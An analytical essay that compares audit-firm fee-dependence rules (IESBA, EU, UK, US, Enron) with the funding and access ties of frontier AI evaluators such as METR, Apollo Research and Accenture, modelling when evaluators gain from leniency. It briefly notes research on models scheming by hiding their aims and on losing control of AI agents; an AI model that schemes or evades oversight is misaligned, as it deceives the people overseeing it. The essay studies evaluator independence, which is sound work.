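The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) issues the international ethics code, which national bodies adopt or adapt. Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), a firm must act when a public-interest client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row. Before signing the second year's opinion, the firm must decide whether a review by an outside accountant would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence, and if so, arrange one. If the share stays above 15% for five years, the firm must resign after the fifth opinion. It can stay only if there is a compelling public-interest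 reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before the firm signs. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and the code does not require the firm to resign.

European Union Regulation 537/2014 also sets a 15% threshold for public-interest entities, but its requirements apply later, after three years above that share. The auditor must then tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to independence with it, and the committee must consider an outside review. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue for up to two more years.

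The regulation separately caps fees for non-audit services. Once an auditor has sold these services to a client for three years in a row, its fees for them cannot exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. If the audit cost €1.0 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million, the cap is 70% of €1.1 million, or €770,000. Services that the law requires do not count toward the cap. The regulation also bans many non-audit services, as Sarbanes-Oxley does in the United States.

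Britain kept both rules after leaving the EU, in its version of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014). Its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has a stricter limit. An auditor cannot continue if a listed or public-interest client will "regularly" supply more than 10% of its fees. Above 5%, it must discuss safeguards with the client. For other clients the limit is 15%, and an outside review is required above 10%. The FRC's standard does not define "regularly", but *Fee dependency limits*, guidance from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, suggests using three years.

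Since December 2024, the FRC has also required auditors to add together the fees from clients with the same controlling owner. If one person owns five private companies that each supply 4% of a firm's fees, they now count as 20%. Penny (2024) explains in *Elevating ethical standards* that the FRC did this because such an owner could dismiss the auditor from all of them at once.

The United States sets no percentage limit on fee dependence. The SEC has a general independence standard, bans certain services and requires fee disclosure. It also requires audit committees to approve any permitted services. Under its rules, an auditor is not independent if an audit partner is paid for selling other services to that partner's audit clients.

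The percentage limits have changed little recently. ICAEW added the international 15% threshold to its own code from July 2025, according to ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients*, and introduced another edition of the code in July 2026. But the stricter FRC standard still applies to audits of British listed companies. The changes IESBA announced with its 2025 handbook concern tax planning, outside experts and sustainability reporting.

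### One client, four sets of rules

A hypothetical firm earns 10 million a year, including 1.6 million (16%) from one client. The client pays 1.0 million for the audit and 0.6 million for permitted advice, and all these amounts stay the same each year.

| Rules | If the client is listed | If the client is an ordinary private company |
|---|---|---|
| International code | Firm considers an outside review in year 2 and resigns after year 5, unless the exception applies | No set step below 30% |
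| EU | Firm informs the audit committee after year 3 and can stay for at most two more years | Regulation does not apply |
| UK | Firm resigns or declines the work if it expects the share to stay above 10% | Same result, because the limit is 15% |
| US | No fixed limit; the SEC applies its general standard | Usually outside the SEC's rules |

The fee for advice is 60% of the audit fee, which is within the 70% cap. The firm could also easily get under the 15% limit by cutting the fee for advice by about 118,000. The client would then pay 1.482 million of the firm's 9.882 million in total fees. It would have almost as much influence as before, but the firm would have no further duties under the 15% rules.

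The British limit is much harder to meet. The firm would need another 6 million a year from other clients, or would have to cut this client's fees to about 933,000, which is less than the audit alone costs.

### Would the limits have caught Enron?

Enron supplied 0.6% of Andersen's income, far below all of these percentages. Even if Enron had paid $100 million a year, its share would have been only a little over 1%. The limits mainly affect small and medium-sized firms, but an office or partner can depend on one client at a firm of any size.

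IESBA tells firms to consider a client's share of the income of one office or partner, but sets no percentage for either. It suggests having an independent review or ensuring that the partner's pay does not depend much on the client. The British standard goes further. If a firm does not share profits across the whole firm, it must measure the client's fees against the income of the part that determines the partner's pay. This follows the theory closely, but a firm that pools profits can still give a partner other reasons to keep a client, such as promotion.

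Under the 70% cap, if the audit fee had stayed at $25 million, Andersen could have earned at most $17.5 million from Enron for other work instead of $27 million. But Enron would still have been the Houston office's dominant client. Enron could also have kept buying $27 million of other work by paying $38.6 million for the audit, which would have given Andersen even more to lose. Like the fee ratio in the early American studies, the cap is based on how a client divides its spending, not on how much the auditor needs the money.

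### Do limits improve audits?

There is little direct evidence on whether limits on fee dependence work. Craswell and colleagues' Australian study found no leniency, which could mean that the 15% guideline there worked or that there was no problem for it to solve. The European reform is hard to evaluate because it introduced the cap, the 15% rule, a list of banned services and compulsory changes of audit firm together, so any later improvement could come from any of them.

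A better test might compare clients just above the 15% limit with clients just below it. This could still mislead, because a firm can trim its fees to stay under the limit, as in the example, and firms that do so may be the most anxious to keep the client.

The indirect evidence gives some support to limits for small firms. Zhang found signs of leniency at smaller American firms, although Hope and Langli found none in Norway. If limits do help, they probably help most at small firms, which also find them hardest to meet.

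### Small firms and market concentration

Small firms told the FRC that its new rule on common owners could start a "downward spiral", according to the FRC's *Key changes to the revised Ethical Standard* (2024). The example above shows how. Suppose the firm resigns from the 1.6 million client, and has two other listed clients that pay 0.9 million and 0.8 million:

- **Before the resignation:** they supply 9% and 8% of 10 million, so both are under the 10% limit.
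- **After it:** the firm earns 8.4 million, and the 0.9 million client now supplies 10.7%.
- **After the firm resigns from that client too:** it earns 7.5 million, and the 0.8 million client also supplies 10.7%.

Neither client became more demanding or paid more. The firm could stop the spiral by finding new clients, and it has some time to do so because the rule includes the word "regularly". The FRC kept the rule but promised to continue discussions with the firms that had raised the concern.

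Fee limits also help to keep listed companies with the largest audit firms. Under the 10% limit, a company that pays its auditor £5 million a year needs a firm with at least £50 million in fees. Britain lets a new firm exceed the limit for up to two years, but only for unlisted clients. The limits are even harder to meet in a market with few buyers. A firm whose clients all pay the same needs at least ten of them under a 10% limit and at least seven under a 15% limit, which is more than an evaluator of frontier AI could easily find. The international code partly addresses this problem by listing a lack of alternative firms as a possible reason to let an auditor stay.

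The FRC's *Ethical standard feedback statement* (2024) reports that nine audit firms and two professional bodies raised issues with the 70% cap, including that counting voluntary checks of environmental reports towards it could limit a company's choice of provider. None of them argued for removing the cap, although audit firms would gain from selling more services. Only the government can change it.

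Arruñada prefers disclosure to legal restrictions. He argues that if firms had to publish how diversified their income was, clients who wanted a credible audit would favour the more diversified ones, which would give firms a reason to reduce their dependence. The international code now requires some disclosure. If a public-interest client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running and does not disclose this itself, the firm generally must. Enron published its payments to Andersen months before it collapsed, which is a warning against relying on disclosure alone. Investors could see the $52 million but not how much of the Houston office's income it represented, and the code's disclosure rule still covers only the client's share of the whole firm's fees.

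## Who pays AI evaluators and what else they depend on

An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's AI models or examines its safety practices. Its position resembles an auditor's, but its funding often comes from sources other than the developer. METR, the evaluator with the most published detail about its terms, takes no money from developers, so it has no fees to lose. It still needs their permission to test unreleased models and see confidential information. Evaluators depend on developers for this access whether or not developers pay them, and some depend on developers for money as well.

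### The evaluators and their clients

Few organisations can do this work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

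There are also few developers to evaluate. METR lists five as past partners: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It charges them nothing, but if they all paid the same fee and METR had no other income, each would supply 20% of its income, more than the 15% at which the international and European audit rules take effect. Even without fees, if one developer withdrew, METR would lose about a fifth of the companies whose unreleased models it has been able to study.

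Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model of this kind, alongside tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But testing downloadable models does not replace access to a developer's unreleased models, internal records and staff.

Developers largely decide how an evaluation takes place. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members engage outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce, so they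 know such contracts first-hand but would also gain from better terms.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish evaluations that the developer agrees to but somebody else funds from those that the developer commissions and pays for. They argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases, and evaluators have complained of limited information and very short deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that want evaluation to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which is partly why they criticise the present system. However, the developers' own industry body describes much the same practice, so the point about control does not depend on that aim.

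### How much testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the body that ran it and to that body's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations mapped, or nearly five per system card. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

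The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than if it were allocated by chance.

However, donors specialise, so one that supports an AI evaluator is likely to support another. This would produce more concentration than chance would, even if no donor cared what the evaluators found. The result shows that many evaluators would suffer if a few funders stopped giving, but not that the funders influence the findings.

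System cards are also an imperfect record of outside testing, because developers write them and can leave out tests whose results they dislike. Counting evaluations gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of work inside a company, so the share of outside evaluations could overstate or understate how much outsiders contribute. The funding data are incomplete too, since they include only what evaluators and funders disclose.

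### Evaluators with commercial ties

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" evaluators, giving outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

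*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This second relationship makes the incentives harder to assess. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so a quarrel with Anthropic could put more than the evaluation fees at risk, much as an auditor can lose consulting work by upsetting a client. But Accenture also has some leverage, because Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer. Anthropic's payments are probably a small share of Accenture's total income, but they could be a much larger share of Faculty's. The people doing the evaluation would then depend on Anthropic far more than their parent company does,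 just as Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron more than the firm as a whole did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets this standard only if "depend" means more than being paid. Audit regulators also have to decide when payment becomes dependence, and they mostly set the limit as a percentage of the audit firm's fees.

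An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be "financially independent" of the developers. The law will also change the balance of power between developers and auditors, because developers will need an auditor, although not any particular one.

Scale AI, a commercial firm that also tests models, agreed to run tests created by the US government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Developers can choose whether to share their results with the institute, so the results it receives may look better than the full set, even if Scale AI grades every model fairly.

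An evaluator can have a working relationship with AI developers without being paid by them. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems and raises donations through the platform Manifund. Developers have used its tools to align models, including Claude 4, and governments have used them to evaluate models. Such an organisation wants developers to adopt its tools, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, though a much weaker one than needing their fees.

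### How METR pays for its work

METR relies mainly on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, as well as individuals and pooled funds. Britain's AI Security Institute, itself an AI evaluator, also helps to fund METR. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.

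METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier, undated appeal, METR described a looser policy. It was open to donations from developers' employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. That limit would have allowed METR to depend heavily on people whose salaries and shares came from the companies under evaluation.

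Developers give METR free tokens, the units of text in which they measure and sell the use of their models. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens are therefore a benefit in kind, and an evaluator that lost them would have to pay for its ordinary research tools as well as its tests.

The value of the tokens is still a poor guide to an evaluator's dependence. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year from donations and receives tokens worth $500,000 from each of four developers. Each developer then supplies about 4% of the evaluator's $12 million in total resources, well below every audit threshold. The evaluator could replace one developer's tokens by raising another $500,000, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

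Donors can be as important to an evaluator as a client is to an auditor. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for independent assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it. Even so, Redwood was spending its reserves, and a funder that had supplied most of them would have had considerable influence over its future.

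METR also competes with developers for staff. It has said that the rising pay developers offer limits its hiring, and that this is one reason it needs more donations. In late 2025 it reported that its three main programmes could each use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. Anthropic's expected investment alongside Accenture averages more than 13 times that total per year. If both plans work out, evaluation funded by developers could soon outgrow evaluation funded by donors.

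### Donors who have invested in developers

A ban on company money still allows donations from people who own part of a company. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleged on social media that METR depends on donors whose wealth is tied to Anthropic's shares. Bass named Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, and claimed that METR was in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

That last claim conflicts with METR's statement that it has taken no money from AI companies. METR's donor list also names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by Good Ventures, but it mentions "many others", so either could still have donated. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, but that METR has since deliberately diversified its funding.

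METR has a less direct tie of this kind through donations it received on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the newsletter, one of the fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. METR does not say on its funding page how much of its income came this way, so the tie's importance is hard to assess.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic would make METR lenient only if METR expected a harsh report to reduce its donations. A harsh report could lower Anthropic's share price and leave Tallinn with less to give, but this seems a weak incentive, since a single report would rarely change a large company's value by much. Tallinn's displeasure would be a more direct threat, but someone who pays for safety evaluations presumably wants evaluators to find problems, and might be more disappointed by a report that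 missed one.

SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' safety practices, has closer ties to Anthropic. According to the newsletter, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and an observer on Anthropic's board, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first of 12 companies, but has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. A high rank with a low score could reflect an honest rating of a weak industry. It could also reflect mild favouritism, because an evaluator can be strict with everyone and still slightly less strict with one company.

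Funders may influence evaluation more by choosing which evaluators to fund than by pressuring any one of them. If a few donors share a view of which risks matter, the organisations that agree with them will grow, even if each reports exactly what it believes. The newsletter makes this argument about Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant. The newsletter's figures need care because it gives $336 million in one place as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and in another as its spending on all causes since 2011.

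METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they can't judge how much to discount it without knowing the size of a donor's contribution.

### What METR conceded for access

METR has given the most detailed account of how access affects an evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

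The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement, because earlier contracts had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. It notified the companies by sending them a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

In a footnote, METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected both the design of the project and its judgement on particular points:

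- **Silent exit:** a company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- **Redactions:** companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting, and told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- **Unflattering claims:** METR left out some that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
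- **Comparisons:** METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

The right to leave silently is probably the most serious of these. If five companies joined such a project and the evaluator found an alarming problem at one, that company could leave. The report would then show that none of four companies had the problem, when in fact one of five did. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened. But the option gives a company power even if it never uses it, because the evaluator knows throughout the project that an unwelcome finding could end the company's participation. This bears on the honesty condition because it makes the evaluator more likely to lose a client by being honest.

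The omission of unflattering claims is easier to defend, because any careful evaluator should leave out a claim that it cannot support and does not need. But if METR dropped weak criticism and kept weak praise, the report would favour the companies even though each omission was reasonable. In its footnote, METR mentions omitting only unflattering claims and attributes this to the importance of its relationships, which suggests that it treated flattering and unflattering claims at least somewhat differently.

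METR wrote that "we stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations". It also acknowledged that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. This openness counts in its favour, since an evaluator that wanted to hide its concessions would hardly have published them. Its confidence in the conclusions is weaker evidence, because in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people who knew that their role had influenced their judgement still greatly underestimated by how much.

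### From approval to redaction

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR more access, including company equipment and workspace for a team of six (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's website lists about two dozen technical staff, so the team could take up roughly a quarter of its technical capacity. An audit researcher would see this share as another measure of client importance, based on staff time instead of fees.

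Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact sensitive information, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). One of METR's first reports after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

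This time, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, but METR's readers cannot check it.

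Readers of a financial audit do not see the auditor's evidence either, but PCAOB inspectors can examine the evidence behind an American audit. No comparable body oversees AI auditors yet, though Brundage and colleagues are calling for one. For now, only METR and Anthropic know whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Even so, METR published a disagreement with Anthropic on the same day. In August, Anthropic had issued a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

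This is some evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still contradict it in public. The disagreement was mild, since METR accepted the main conclusion and called the crossing only plausible. A better test would be a finding that made Anthropic lose a product launch or a large customer. Outsiders also cannot compare the review with one by an evaluator that had the same information and nothing to lose.

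### Social ties and the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators and developers also share friends, offices and former colleagues. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has also worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some developers' staff. In late 2025 it hired an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI. Such hires give an evaluator knowledge it could hardly get otherwise, but they also make it likely that its staff will assess people they know.

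Gyges answers the title's question with a flat no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only such authority there as Anthropic could revoke. The last point is the strongest, since METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. The conclusion is more convincing if a "check" must be able to stop a developer from doing something than if it includes publishing unwelcome information, which METR did in November. Under the broader definition, the conclusion goes too far.

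Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. METR's staff helped write it, and METR describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as covering access to models, contingent compensation and recusal.

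Contingent compensation, which is pay that depends on what the evaluator finds, is the crudest way to buy a favourable result, and a standard for evaluators needs to deal with it. But fee dependence can arise without it. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer whatever it reports, but a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. That report would cost the evaluator $400,000 in expected fees in the next year alone. An unpaid evaluator could similarly lose its access after a harsh report.

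Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the evaluation. This works well when a colleague without a conflict can take over. But there are few AI evaluators, and many of them know people at the companies they assess, so strict recusal could exclude some of the most qualified. Recusal also cannot remove a conflict that affects the whole organisation, such as reliance on a major donor or on a developer's permission to continue.

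## What the audit evidence implies for AI evaluators

In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor stays honest because it risks losing its other clients. A frontier AI evaluator may have only five clients. Under the assumptions used earlier, the risk of losing the other four is too small to keep it honest, whether it depends on developers for fees or for access. The evidence on auditors is more encouraging than the theory, since auditors often stayed strict for reasons that had little to do with their other clients. Few of those reasons apply to AI evaluators yet, though new laws could make some apply.

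### An evaluator with five clients

Suppose an evaluator has five developers as clients, and the future quasi-rents from each are worth 1. As in the earlier illustration, an honest but unwelcome report has a 50% chance of losing the client. Leniency has a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case the evaluator would lose half of its quasi-rents from the other four.

- Expected loss from honesty: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
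- Expected loss from leniency: 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2

Leniency is more profitable. Any one of these changes would make honesty at least as profitable:

- The chance that leniency comes to light rises from 10% to 25%.
- The chance that an honest report loses the client falls from 50% to 20%.
- The evaluator would owe damages of at least three times the client's value if its leniency came to light, since 10% of 3 makes up the missing 0.3.

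Even if all four of the other developers left, the expected loss from leniency would be only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 expected loss from honesty. If a regulator withdrew the evaluator's licence, the evaluator would lose the favoured client as well, and the expected loss from leniency would rise to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the same as the loss from honesty.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI evaluators, so the calculation is not evidence that any evaluator is lenient. But an evaluator with only five potential clients mostly can't reduce its dependence by finding more, as an audit firm can.

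### Access in place of fees

For an evaluator that charges nothing, let 1 be the value of access to one developer, including the research and influence it makes possible. If the evaluator can lose only this access, the two expected losses are again 0.5 and 0.2.

Donations can change the result. Suppose future donations are worth 10, and the evaluator would lose half of them if its leniency were discovered. The expected loss from leniency rises to 0.1 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10) = 0.7, so the evaluator does better by being honest. The donations serve as collateral, much as a large audit firm's other clients do.

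But donors may support an evaluator because developers give it access. If losing one developer also cost the evaluator a fifth of its donations, an honest report would have an expected cost of 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5, and leniency would again be more profitable. With these numbers, leniency is more profitable whenever losing one developer would reduce donations by more than 4%.

Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure without quantifying it, warning that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardise their access to future models. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluators that need continuing demand from developers.

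A little evidence comes from outside the frontier companies. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access they relied on, never had more than partial independence. This result is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to continue without anyone else's approval as part of independence. The study's treatment of funding is more useful here. It counts a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

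### When a harsh report alarms the other developers

The calculation so far assumes that the other developers dislike leniency, but they might instead dislike strictness. If an evaluator publishes a damaging report on one developer, the others may wonder whether they are next and offer the evaluator less access or fewer contracts.

Suppose a harsh report costs the evaluator 10% of the value of its four other clients. The expected loss from honesty rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Each additional client would now strengthen the incentive to be lenient, because it adds 0.1 to the expected loss from honesty and only 0.05 to the expected loss from leniency. This reversal of DeAngelo's collateral effect occurs whenever a harsh report costs the evaluator more than 5% of the value of its other clients.

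| Evaluator | Expected loss from honesty | Expected loss from leniency | Chance of exposure at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clients, fees or access only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Access, plus donations that do not depend on it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Access, plus donations that fall by a fifth if one developer leaves | 1.5 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Five clients, and a harsh report alarms the rest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 45% |

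Francis and colleagues found no sign that an audit office lost further clients when one left after a going-concern opinion. That is mildly reassuring, but an audit office's clients usually run different kinds of business, while the five developers face similar criticisms. But developers are rivals, so one of them might welcome a harsh report on a competitor, and might attract suspicion if it dropped the evaluator soon afterwards.

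### Do the restraints on auditors exist in AI?

The most common explanation for strict audits of large clients is that auditors fear shareholder lawsuits. People harmed by an AI model would probably sue its developer first, and might struggle to show that they had relied on an evaluator's report. A small evaluator also could not pay much in damages. An evaluator with $5 million in reserves and no insurance can lose at most 2.5 times the value of a client worth $2 million to it, which is less than the three times needed.

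Lawsuits could even make evaluators more lenient. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its products or share price. They add that evaluators might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if their liability were out of proportion to their fees. They recommend limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, with either the developer or the evaluator remaining liable for any harm.

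Inspection could matter more than lawsuits for auditor independence. Norwegian auditors showed no more leniency to higher-paying clients even though investors there almost never sued, and those auditors had a licensing regulator. In the Gujarat trial, false reports fell sharply under a package of reforms that included random rechecks. AI evaluators have no such inspector. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the PCAOB, with power to set standards and withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They suggest it might have a second evaluator repeat an assessment with the same access. In the meantime, they want developers, donors, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of evaluators' work, including how often two evaluators reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

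Auditors' clients need investors to trust their accounts. AI developers need trust too, but some need it less than others. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling to businesses or releasing products, so customers have little influence over them. Donors and legislators, who do not buy evaluations, are perhaps the people who care most when one is discredited.

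How easily an evaluator's mistakes come to light depends on what it assessed. Once a model is on sale, other researchers can test it, and an evaluator that understated the model's hacking skills would risk embarrassment within weeks. Testing such skills is closer to measuring pollution from a chimney than to judging the value of goodwill. Claims about a company's security, or about models that it uses only internally, are much harder to check. So are judgements about rare disasters. If a report calls a risk negligible when the true chance of disaster is 2% a year, there is a 98% chance that the first year will pass without one. By the earlier table, an evaluator that could be found out only in this way would need 50 other clients of equal size before honesty was in its financial interest.

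Short deadlines also give a lenient evaluator an excuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If such a short evaluation misses something, it is hard to tell whether the evaluator was lenient or rushed. Lack of time also makes even a completely independent evaluator less likely to find problems.

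### The case for trusting evaluators

An evaluator has little to offer except the credibility of its reports. A listed company must buy an audit whatever it thinks of auditors, but developers and donors have mostly supported AI evaluation by choice, and a discredited evaluator would be useless to both. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors' reputations "rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments". The evaluator in the example above would lose access to all five developers and all its donations, 15 in total, if exposure destroyed it. The expected loss from leniency would then be 1.5, enough to match the cost of honesty even where donations depend on access.

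Staff at many evaluators also seem to care about the work for its own sake. METR has said that developers' rising pay makes hiring harder, which suggests that at least some of its staff could earn more elsewhere. They may not be very afraid of losing a contract. Some evaluators have also published unwelcome findings, as METR and SaferAI did about Anthropic.

The assumption that an honest report has a 50% chance of losing the client may also be far too high. A developer that shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report would draw attention to the criticism. Developers may also want to know about dangers in their own models more than the managers of a failing company want a going-concern opinion. If the chance is below 20%, honest reporting is in the evaluator's financial interest even with five clients and no donors.

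Finally, every frontier developer is prominent, and journalists, legislators and competitors look for mistakes in its safety claims. Similar public attention may be one reason American auditors were briefly stricter with important clients in 2003, after Enron.

These are good reasons to doubt that evaluators would hide a serious danger they had clearly found, but they are weaker where the evidence is ambiguous. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people who thought they were being impartial still favoured the side that had hired them. A sense of mission may not reduce this bias, and it could make evaluators value access more. An evaluator who believes that working inside a developer reduces the risk of catastrophe has an unselfish reason to avoid a dispute that would end the work.

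The audit evidence supports this distinction, since the signs of leniency in American audit offices appeared in accounting estimates, where auditors can reasonably disagree, rather than in going-concern opinions. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator that reports its test scores accurately but gives the developer the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a risk is "low", which weaknesses are worth mentioning, and how the developer compares with its rivals. Anyone checking an evaluator for leniency should probably examine these judgments first.

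### Fee limits and outside clients

Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators avoid relying heavily on revenue from any one client. They doubt that the 10% and 15% limits used for auditors would suit this market, because there are so few frontier developers that evaluators may find it difficult to stay under them, and they suggest that a higher limit might be needed. Under a 25% limit, an evaluator could have five equal clients at 20% each, but if one left, the other four would each reach the limit.

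An evaluator could meet a lower limit by also working for other kinds of client. If five developers each paid it $1 million a year, it would need another $5 million a year from elsewhere to meet a 10% limit, or about $1.7 million to meet a 15% limit.

An evaluator that met the limit could still earn more by being lenient than by being honest. For honesty to be more profitable in the five-client calculation, the outside work would have to be worth as much as the work for six developers, or more than half of the evaluator's business. The outside clients would also have to punish leniency as readily as the developers do. A hospital that pays for a test of its diagnostic software might never hear that the evaluator had been lenient with a frontier developer.

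Outside work could also distract an evaluator, as consulting seems to distract audit offices. Clients that want help adopting a developer's models, as Accenture's do, would give the evaluator another reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between evaluation and consulting, which would limit how much evaluators could rely on this remedy.

A fee limit reduces dependence on one developer's money and leaves dependence on access as it was.

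Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for individuals. The person leading an evaluation should own no shares in the developer, and others should disclose any they own. They would prefer waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators, but because experts are scarce, they would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors. They also suggest that lead evaluators sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. These rules reduce personal conflicts of interest, but an evaluator can still need the developer's permission to return the next year.

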